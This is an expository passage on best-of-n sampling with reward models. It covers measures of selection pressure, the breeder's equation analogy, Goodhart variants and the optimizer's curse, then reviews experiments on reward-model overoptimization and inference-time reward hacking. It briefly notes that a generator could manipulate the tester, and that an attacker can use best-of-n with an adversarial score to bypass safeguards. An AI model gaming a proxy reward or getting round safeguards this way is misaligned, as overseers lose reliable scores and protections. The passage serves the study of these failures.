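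Pooling answers to different questions can also make a tester look better than it is. Iyengar found that a verifier of software repairs scored a right patch above a wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% when both patches were for the same task. Part of the higher figure came from recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help the verifier choose between patches for the same task.

Accuracy can be much lower among good answers, which differ less. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) measured how often scores based on written criteria agreed with a stronger judge about which of two answers from a capable model was better. Agreement was 40.3% with criteria written from the prompt alone and reached 49.2% after the criteria were refined using examples of very good answers.

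Failures among the top-scoring answers may nevertheless be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, all involving the same set of programming tasks. Ordinary ranking accuracy on the same tasks was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help. With only 32 answers per prompt, however, the experiment could not reveal faults confined to rarer answers.

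## How selection pressure grows with the number of candidates

A system that draws a thousand candidates will often find answers too rare to turn up among 32. Whether it returns one of them depends on how strongly it selects. *Selection pressure* is the gap the tester creates between the distribution of returned answers and the generator's own distribution. With one candidate there is no gap. With more, researchers measure it by the winner's rank, the winner's score or the KL divergence between the two distributions. All three measures depend only on the proxy score, so a rise in any of them does not mean that the answers have improved.

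### Rank and score

Suppose a system picks the best of n candidates and then draws one more answer from the same generator. If no two scores tie, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra answer beats the winner with probability 1/(n + 1), so the winner's *win rate* is n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain the formula.

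Win rate is easy to interpret, but it soon gets close to its ceiling, reaching 94% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. It is also based only on the tester's scores. For WebGPT's best-of-64 system, the formula gives 98.5%, but people preferred the system's answers to the plain imitation model's 68% of the time.

The *expected top score* is the average height of the winner's score above the generator's mean, in standard deviations. It depends on how the scores are distributed. For a normal distribution, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact value as an integral, which for the highest of n draws is

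∫ x × n Φ(x)^(n − 1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. The integral has no simple solution, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found that (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ comes close to it. The result is about 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.24 at n = 1,000.

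Reward-model scores may not be normally distributed, and at large n the shape of the distribution strongly affects how far the best score is above the mean. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the best of 1,000 is on average only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, because no score can exceed the upper limit. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the best is on average 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. Win rate is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

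### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the two distributions directly. For each answer that best-of-n returns, take the logarithm of how many times more probable best-of-n makes it than the generator does, then average over the returned answers:

KL = average of log [Pₙ(y | x) / P(y | x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If selection made every answer it returned ten times as probable, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

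When scores never tie, the formula for best-of-n follows in four steps.

1. Give each answer its percentile u, the share of the generator's output that scores below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n candidates are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ is n u^(n − 1), and this is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u.
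3. The divergence is the average of log(n u^(n − 1)) over winners, which equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).
4. The average of log u over winners is the integral of n u^(n − 1) log u from 0 to 1, which is −1/n.

So the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh (2024) derives the same integral in a different way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

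The factor in the second step shows how selection changes the probability of each answer. At n = 16, only answers in the top 17% become more probable. The very best become 16 times as probable, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less probable.

Best-of-n has a divergence below log n. OpenAI points out that one might guess log n, since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. Drawing until an answer falls in the top sixteenth would give a divergence of log 16, or 2.8 nats. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8 nats because its winner misses the top sixteenth about a third of the time.

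### When the same answer comes up twice

Two draws from a language model can be identical, and then they tie. Beirami and colleagues showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had used as the exact value of the divergence, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of returning the better output approaches 1, twice its original value, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula rises without limit. The win rate against a fresh draw never exceeds 0.75, because half of all fresh draws are also the better output and a tie counts as half a win.

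For long answers the correction is usually tiny. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single answer has a probability above δ. With a thousand candidates and a δ of one in a billion, the overstatement is at most 0.002 nats. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the formula gave far too high a value even at around 20 candidates.

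Different answers can also get the same score, and with a pass-or-fail tester most of them do. Mroueh extends the upper bound to tied scores. If a share w of the generator's output passes and the system picks at random among the passes, the divergence can't exceed log(1/w), however many candidates the system draws. On a problem where 0.73% of programs passed the worked examples, which was AlphaCode's average, filtering could produce a divergence of at most 4.9 nats. This is less than the 12.8 nats the formula would give for a million samples, because the filter doesn't rank the programs that pass.

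### What each step costs

The table gives the three measures for normally distributed scores with no ties. The top scores for small n agree with those in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing them.

| n | Chance of beating a fresh draw | Expected top score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
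| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 3.85 | 8.21 |

Once n is large, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 nats. The expected top score grows even more slowly. It rises by 0.73 standard deviations from 100 candidates to 1,000, and by 0.61 from 1,000 to 10,000. Getting twice as far above the mean as the expected top score of 16 candidates takes nearly 3,000 candidates.

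OpenAI calls this logarithmic growth the main limitation of best-of-n and considers the method suitable only for a small amount of optimization. Its teams typically reached 10 nats with reinforcement learning, which would take best-of-n about 60,000 candidates per question. Needing so many candidates also limits the damage a bad tester can do, since an operator is unlikely to reach very high pressure by accident.

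The smooth growth in the table depends on there always being a better answer to find. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. After a few dozen draws, the system nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence levels off at about log 4, or 1.4 nats. It stays there until n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear, then climbs towards 9.2 nats as selection makes that output common. If the best output had a probability of zero, the generator would never produce it, so the divergence would stay at 1.4 nats however large n became.

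### The comparison with selective breeding

Breeders also choose by an imperfect measure, and an equation predicts their gain. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* gives it as R = h²S, citing the geneticist Jay Lush. S is the *selection differential*, how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose a herd averages 8,000 litres of milk a year, the chosen cows average 9,000 and heritability is 0.3. If the bulls are equally good, the daughters should average 8,300. The other 700 litres of the chosen cows' advantage came from feed, luck and other factors that calves do not inherit.

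A second version of the equation, which *The value of early root development traits in breeding programs* takes from a textbook by Falconer and Mackay, is closer to best-of-n:

R = i × r × σ.

Here i is the selection differential in standard deviations, r is the accuracy of selection, and σ is the spread of true genetic merit. For best-of-n, i is the expected top score, r is the correlation between proxy score and true quality, and σ is the spread of true quality among the candidates. The correlation corresponds to h, the square root of heritability, because r equals h when a breeder selects on the trait itself.

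If the tester's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, selecting from 16 candidates should raise true quality by 0.88 standard deviations, and selecting from 100 should raise it by 1.25. With a correlation of 0.7, 16 candidates would give almost the same gain, 1.24. Plant breeders make a similar calculation when they decide whether to test more plants or test each plant more carefully. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* distinguishes the selection intensity a breeder sets, i, from the intensity realized, i × h. Similarly, the operator of a best-of-n system sets n, but the tester's accuracy determines how much of the selection pressure acts on true quality.

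The equation carries over well to a single round of selection, but breeding has many rounds and best-of-n has only one. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* describes a breeding cycle that includes recombination, evaluation and the choice of parents for new crosses. Each cycle therefore starts from a better population and produces combinations that did not exist before. An idealized breeder might pick the best of ten organisms, raise ten offspring whose scores average the parent's and vary as widely as the first group's, then pick the best of those and raise ten more in the same way. The best of the last group would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the starting average, after 30 organisms in all. A single round of best-of-n would need roughly 300,000 candidates to reach that score.

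Heritability also accounts for a loss that best-of-n does not have. Part of a prize cow's yield may come from combinations of genes that break up when she reproduces. Best-of-n returns the winning answer itself, so the only loss between score and quality comes from the tester's error.

The more important difference is that the accuracy of selection may vary among the candidates. According to *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, the breeder's equation strictly applies to a single population in which the correlation between true merit and its estimate is uniform. A set of candidates may be more like several populations, with sound answers in one and fluent but wrong answers in another. If the correlation is positive, the equation also implies that more selection pressure always improves quality, so it can't explain the fall in accuracy that Yu and colleagues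 found at large n. The relation between score and quality must have been different among the highest-scoring candidates.

### The best trade of score against divergence

A system could raise its score by returning the same high-scoring text every time, but developers usually want better answers that otherwise resemble what the generator would have written. They use a low KL divergence from the generator as a rough measure of that resemblance, and look for the way of reweighting the generator's answers that gives the highest win rate at a given divergence.

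*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest win rate against the original model for a given divergence from it. This optimum multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c sets the divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by n u^(n − 1) instead, but wins nearly as often at the same divergence. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the optimum wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%.

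Best-of-n also comes close to the theoretical limit on expected score. Mroueh shows that if scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For best-of-16, this limit is 1.92 and the actual gain is 1.77, or 92% of the limit. Best-of-1,000 reaches 94% of its limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under strong assumptions about how the generator produces text, that best-of-n and the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL limit become equivalent as the divergence grows. In simulations with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the two distributions differed by at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

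Best-of-n is not always close to optimal. In an example plotted in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it stays well below the best achievable tradeoff until n is about 50. It also wastes computation. Beirami and colleagues compared it with drawing answers one at a time until one exceeds a fixed score. By their formulas, when this rule has the same divergence as best-of-16, its win rate is 92% instead of 94%, but it needs only about six draws on average.

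KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much the answers have changed. As OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal" (nats are the units of KL divergence). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that the answers of trained models differed greatly in length in ways that their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect, and they warn that models with the same divergence may behave very differently.

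Near-optimality on the proxy score does not guarantee true quality, because the result holds for any score used to rank the answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch assume that this score is the true one. By the same theorem, best-of-n would be a nearly optimal way to get long answers if a system ranked them by length, or bad answers if it reversed a good tester's scores. Beirami and colleagues note that an attacker can use best-of-n with an adversarial score to bypass a model's safeguards.

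A guarantee about quality needs a further assumption about the tester. Mroueh shows that if the proxy score is always within ε of true quality, their average gains differ by at most 2ε. Aminian and colleagues bound how far best-of-n falls short of the best possible answer. Their bound also depends on the tester's largest error, and on how much probability the generator gives to the best answers. High accuracy on typical pairs doesn't rule out a large error. If a reward model gives its highest scores to a rare, bad kind of answer, as in the earlier example, best-of-n will find those answers with almost the least divergence possible.

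## Why the winner's score overstates its quality

An answer can score highly because it is good, because the tester overrates it, or both. Selecting the highest score therefore favours overrated answers as well as good ones, and the winner's score tends to exceed its quality. This happens even if the tester has no systematic bias. The overstatement doesn't by itself make the returned answers worse, so the fall in accuracy that Yu and colleagues found needs a further explanation.

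### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four variants.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
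- *Extremal*: selection reaches extreme cases, where the relationship that held for ordinary cases breaks down. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds what the gauge can measure.
- *Causal*: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises them without teaching anyone anything.
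- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals influences the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so both can arise within one query. A causal effect needs an intervention, and plain best-of-n only chooses among finished texts. A tester can still reward a feature that correlates with correctness but doesn't cause it. In the cinema example, numbered steps might often accompany right answers because careful work produces both. A reward model trained to favour numbered steps will then favour tidy wrong answers, such as the £20 one. Manheim and Garrabrant class such mistakes as regressional or extremal when the system only selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), give a similar example with answer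 length and say that it would look like a regressional effect in their experiments.

An adversarial effect requires an agent to manipulate the proxy. In plain best-of-n, the generator is the only model that could do this, since a finished candidate can't change in response to the tester. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this effect in their experiments, because they thought their models were too weak to use such strategies.

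### Selecting noise along with quality

The regressional effect is easy to calculate if a candidate's score s is its true quality q plus an independent error e, and both q and e are normally distributed with a mean of zero. We measure all three in standard deviations of quality, so q has a variance of 1, and v is the variance of e.

1. The scores have variance 1 + v. If mₙ is the expected top score of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's average score is mₙ × √(1 + v).
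2. A candidate with score s has an expected quality of s / (1 + v). When v = 1, quality and error contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. For other values of v, quality's share of the score is its share of the variance.
3. The system picks the winner by score alone, so the same rule applies to the winner. Its expected quality is mₙ × √(1 + v) / (1 + v), or mₙ / √(1 + v).

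With v = 1 and n = 100, the winner's score is about 3.5, but its true quality is about 1.8. The table gives the results for other values of n with the same tester.

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality with a perfect tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
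| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and quality widens as n grows, but quality rises in every row. A noisier tester slows the rise without reversing it. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of 7.9 and a quality of 0.79. Average quality follows the breeder's equation with an accuracy of 1/√(1 + v), so under a regressional effect alone, an extra candidate helps on average, though it will sometimes displace a better one.

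### The optimizer's curse

The same overstatement affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the overstatement would average about 2.

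The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, correcting a simulation error that had led them to report 0.22. The chance of picking the best option at that spacing is 73%. At two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.21 and the chance is 92%.

Disappointment is therefore greatest when all the options are equally good and the choice makes no difference. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. A reader's comment compares it with contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. The blogger agrees that this *winner's curse* has a similar mathematical structure. The contractor has to do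 the work at the price bid, whereas someone using best-of-n is misled only if they take the winner's score at face value.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the equal-variance example, this means halving every score, which gives the right expected quality for the winner. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat because it can be corrected this way. But halving the scores doesn't change their order, so best-of-n returns the same answer.

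The correction can change which candidate is chosen if the tester is more reliable on some candidates than on others. A candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. One that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6, so it is the better choice despite its lower score. Making this comparison requires the error variance for each candidate, which can't be determined from a single score.

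### When very large errors are not rare enough

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are less rare under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The lognormal and Pareto distributions, which economists use for quantities such as incomes, are heavy-tailed.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the score is 10. If quality and error are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a quality of 5 and an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10, because two fairly extreme values are much more likely than one hugely extreme value. If quality is still normal but the probability density of a large error x falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, a quality of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 and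 an error of 5, so the high score is almost no evidence of quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. The proof assumes that error and quality are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality. Under these assumptions, the average quality of answers scoring above a cutoff approaches the generator's average as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those answers grows without limit.

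The theorems cover answers that score above a cutoff, but they extend to best-of-n when scores don't tie. Once the runner-up's score is known, the winner is a random draw from all possible answers that score higher. The runner-up's score therefore acts as a cutoff, and it rises as n grows. With heavy-tailed error, the winner's quality improves at first and eventually falls back towards the average.

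In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies. In Kwa and colleagues' limit, the selected answer is no worse than a single random answer, but a user who could have stopped at a moderate n would still do worse by drawing more.

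Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize KL divergence. If error is heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help, because a model can give extremely overrated answers rarely enough to keep the divergence close to zero but often enough to make its average score arbitrarily high. They note that a bounded reward would prevent this. In best-of-n, however, squashing all the scores into the range from 0 to 1 would preserve their order, so the same answer would win.

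They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling would overrate found only modest scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write. Light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. These two small, early models also may not be typical of later ones.

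If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, adding candidates should never lower the winner's quality. Gao and colleagues found that quality did fall, so Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. They give an example in which the tester is unbiased at every level of quality and no error is heavy-tailed. Quality is normally distributed. The tester adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average, and it scores all other answers exactly.

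The error in this example averages zero for good, bad and middling answers, yet a score above 5 is nearly 19,000 times as likely to belong to a middling answer as to an excellent one. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality at zero, but working through their formula gives one, because the better middling answers need a slightly smaller error to reach an extreme score. Either way, average quality stops improving, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

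### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

Yano and colleagues analyse a simple form of this dependence in their paper on tail competition. They consider questions where each answer is either right or wrong, and model the scores of right and wrong answers with separate distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

For normal scores, the highest of m draws is roughly

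mean + standard deviation × √(2 log m).

With few candidates, the mean scores matter most. As the number of candidates grows, the standard deviation is multiplied by a larger factor, so the group with the larger spread eventually produces the highest score. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy therefore rises and then falls.

Above a certain score, an answer can become less likely to be right as its score rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a generator's answers are right and that scores are normally distributed. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 1.33 is right 80% of the time. At a score of 2 the probability is 67%, and at 3 it is only 6%. Any answer that scores above about 2.3 is more likely to be wrong than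 right.

| n | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

The generator and the tester are the same in every row. Half of the candidates are right, and the tester ranks a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. This is an extremal effect, since a higher score is good evidence of a right answer over most of the range but evidence against it at the top. The winners at n = 1,000 are ordinary wrong answers that happen to get unusually high scores, so the effect doesn't require a trick or a special class of bad answer.

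The example is one of four cases, which Yano and colleagues call phases. Accuracy on pairs again determines whether a second candidate helps, but the outcome as the number of candidates grows depends on which group has the heavier upper tail.

| Going from one candidate to two | With very many candidates | Overall pattern | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Accuracy approaches 100% | Steady improvement | Right answers have the higher mean and at least as large a spread |
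| Hurts | Accuracy approaches 100% | Fall, then recovery | Right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread |
| Helps | Accuracy approaches zero | Rise, then fall | Right answers have the higher mean but the smaller spread |
| Hurts | Accuracy approaches zero | Steady decline | Right answers have the lower mean and no larger a spread |

If the two groups have identical score distributions, the tester can't distinguish them and accuracy stays the same.

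The steady-improvement case includes noise that affects right and wrong answers equally, which agrees with the winner's curse calculation. With a perfect tester, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues show that even in this case, it shrinks much more slowly with an imperfect tester, roughly as a power of n when right answers have the larger spread.

Their analysis also changes the significance of heavy tails. The scores as a whole can be heavy-tailed without harm, provided that right answers dominate the top of the range. Best-of-n's success depends on which answers are in the tail, and under Kwa and colleagues' independence assumption, those answers are mostly of average quality.

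### Where the turn comes

To estimate when accuracy will turn, Yano and colleagues ask when the top wrong score catches up with the top right score. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers. Ignoring the proportions of right and wrong answers, the two top scores are equal when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n).

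Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With a difference of 1 between the means, n* depends on the difference in spread as follows.

| Difference in standard deviations | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 259 |
| 0.25 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, meaning that it keeps only the largest terms and so only approximates the number of candidates that maximizes accuracy. In the invented example, n* is about 7, while accuracy peaks at n = 5. The approximation √(2 log n) also overstates the top score, giving 3.03 at n = 100 where the exact value is 2.51. The formula for n* also leaves out the share of answers that are right, although wrong answers have more chances at a high score when right ones are scarce.

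In the table, reducing the difference in spread from 0.3 to 0.25 multiplies n* by more than ten. To calculate n* for a particular question, one has to estimate two standard deviations from a limited number of scores, and a small error in either can move the crossover from hundreds of candidates to thousands. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why some testers fail early and others late than for predicting the exact crossover.

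### What real reward-model scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with problems from mathematics, formal proof and programming collections. They scored 10,000 answers for each pair with six reward models. They then drew sets of n answers from the 10,000 and recorded how often the highest-scoring answer in a set was right.

Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the larger spread. This combination, which makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows, seems to be the usual one.

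Accuracy over the whole collection nevertheless kept rising. With one of the Skywork reward models, it went from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. Accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% in a subset made up of cases where selection went wrong, so this fall indicates how severe the effect can be but not how common it is. Near n = 8,192, the result for each problem also depends heavily on a few answers at the top of a pool of 10,000.

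The difference may arise partly because n* is often larger than any practical number of candidates. Yano and colleagues report average scores that we can use to estimate it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the same Skywork model gave right answers a mean of 6.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and wrong answers a mean of 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 2.7, which puts n* at around 125. For Pythia-12B, a much weaker generator, on MATH, the means differed by 4.4 but the standard deviations by only about 0.1, so the crossover would never occur in practice. Both estimates are rough because they pool scores from different problems, while the theory applies to each problem separately.

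Another reason may be that the extra spread is on the low side. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail towards low values than towards high ones with all six reward models. Extremely low scores for some wrong answers increase the standard deviation without helping any of them win. The formula for n* assumes normal scores, which are symmetric, so it counts this spread as if it also produced high-scoring wrong answers. In a test of fit on MATH problems, the normal distribution was acceptable for the smallest Skywork model's scores on 45% of problems for right answers and 23% for wrong ones. A skewed version of the normal distribution was acceptable on 65% and 43%.

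The experiment therefore supports the general mechanism more strongly than it supports the normal-score formula. Finding out whether more candidates will do harm requires comparing right and wrong answers near the top of the score range, because the overall standard deviations of their scores can be misleading.

### Is a fall inevitable?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question without assuming a particular distribution of scores. It defines the *hacking threshold* as the level of selection beyond which true quality falls even though the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, this threshold is a number of candidates.

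They assume that no two answers get the same score, so each answer can be placed at its percentile. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of those answers by n u^(n − 1), so the winner's expected quality is

∫ Q(u) × n u^(n − 1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem covers best-of-n and other methods that shift probability towards higher scores in a similarly regular way. They prove that, for any true quality that is bounded and never negative, expected quality has at most one turning point. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the rise followed by a fall reward hacking and the fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". The same four patterns appear in Yano and colleagues' phases.

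As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose an answer is right if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. This satisfies the stated conditions. The chance that the winner is right is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 40 and 63% at n = 1,000. The curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if Q itself has at most one turning point, for example if quality improves with the score up to some percentile and declines after it. That may often be a reasonable assumption, but it concerns the tester and would need checking.

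Average quality over many questions can have several turning points as more candidates are drawn, even when the curve for each question has only one. Accuracy on one group of questions may peak and collapse before it starts to rise on another. Someone who sees the average begin to fall therefore can't conclude, as they could with a single turning point, that drawing more candidates won't bring it back up.

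Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and their abstract describes the rise and fall as an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods. "Inevitable" is too strong even if Q has only one turning point, because the theorem also allows steady improvement. Quality also improves steadily when an imperfect tester's errors are normal and independent of quality. With very many candidates, the winner's expected quality approaches that of answers at the top of the score range. A fall is certain only if those answers are worse, on average, than what the system would return with fewer candidates.

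## Experiments that measured quality as candidates were added

Whether extra candidates eventually lower quality depends on how good the highest-scoring answers are, which only an experiment can show. Human judgement is the natural measure of true quality for open-ended requests, but measuring how quality changes as candidates are added takes many judgements, which are expensive.

### A large reward model in place of people

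In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. They defined true quality as the gold model's score. The experiment had four steps.

1. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
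2. The gold model labelled whichever answer it scored higher as the better one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept back a tenth for validation.
3. The team trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They used each proxy to select among n candidates and recorded the winner's gold score.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the results:

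R(d) = d × (α − βd).

R is the gain in gold score over the generator's average answer, and α and β are constants that differ between proxies. At small d the gain is close to the straight line αd, which is roughly what a noisy but otherwise sound tester would produce. As d grows, the βd² term bends the curve downwards. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

The gain therefore disappears at twice the d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain declines slowly as candidates are added. If a proxy's curve peaks at n = 100, the formula gives the following:

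| n | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66% |
| 16 | 92% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 56% |

Sixteen candidates would give the same quality as a thousand, and quality would fall to that of a single answer only at about five million. If real testers follow this curve, generating ten times as many candidates as the peak requires mostly wastes computation.

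Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and describe its predictions as accurate. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. But the formula can't hold for every n, because under it quality falls without limit. As n grows, the selected answer's quality must approach that of the answers the proxy scores highest, which is finite.

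The team attributes the βd² term mainly to extremal effects, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They attribute part of the gap between the proxy score and the gold score to regressional effects, which make α smaller than the slope of the proxy score. This is an interpretation of the fitted constants, and they did not test it separately.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

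With the generator and the data fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β decreased as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were more robust to selection.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a logistic loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. The average loss on validation data was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. The extra passes did not improve the gold score at all.

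The team suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand selection equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could predict a proxy's robustness from its validation loss.

A larger generator did not make overoptimization worse, though the team compared only two sizes. With the same 12-million-parameter proxy, the 6-billion-parameter generator gave better answers before selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The team had expected the larger generator's gold score to peak earlier.

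### The comparison with reinforcement learning

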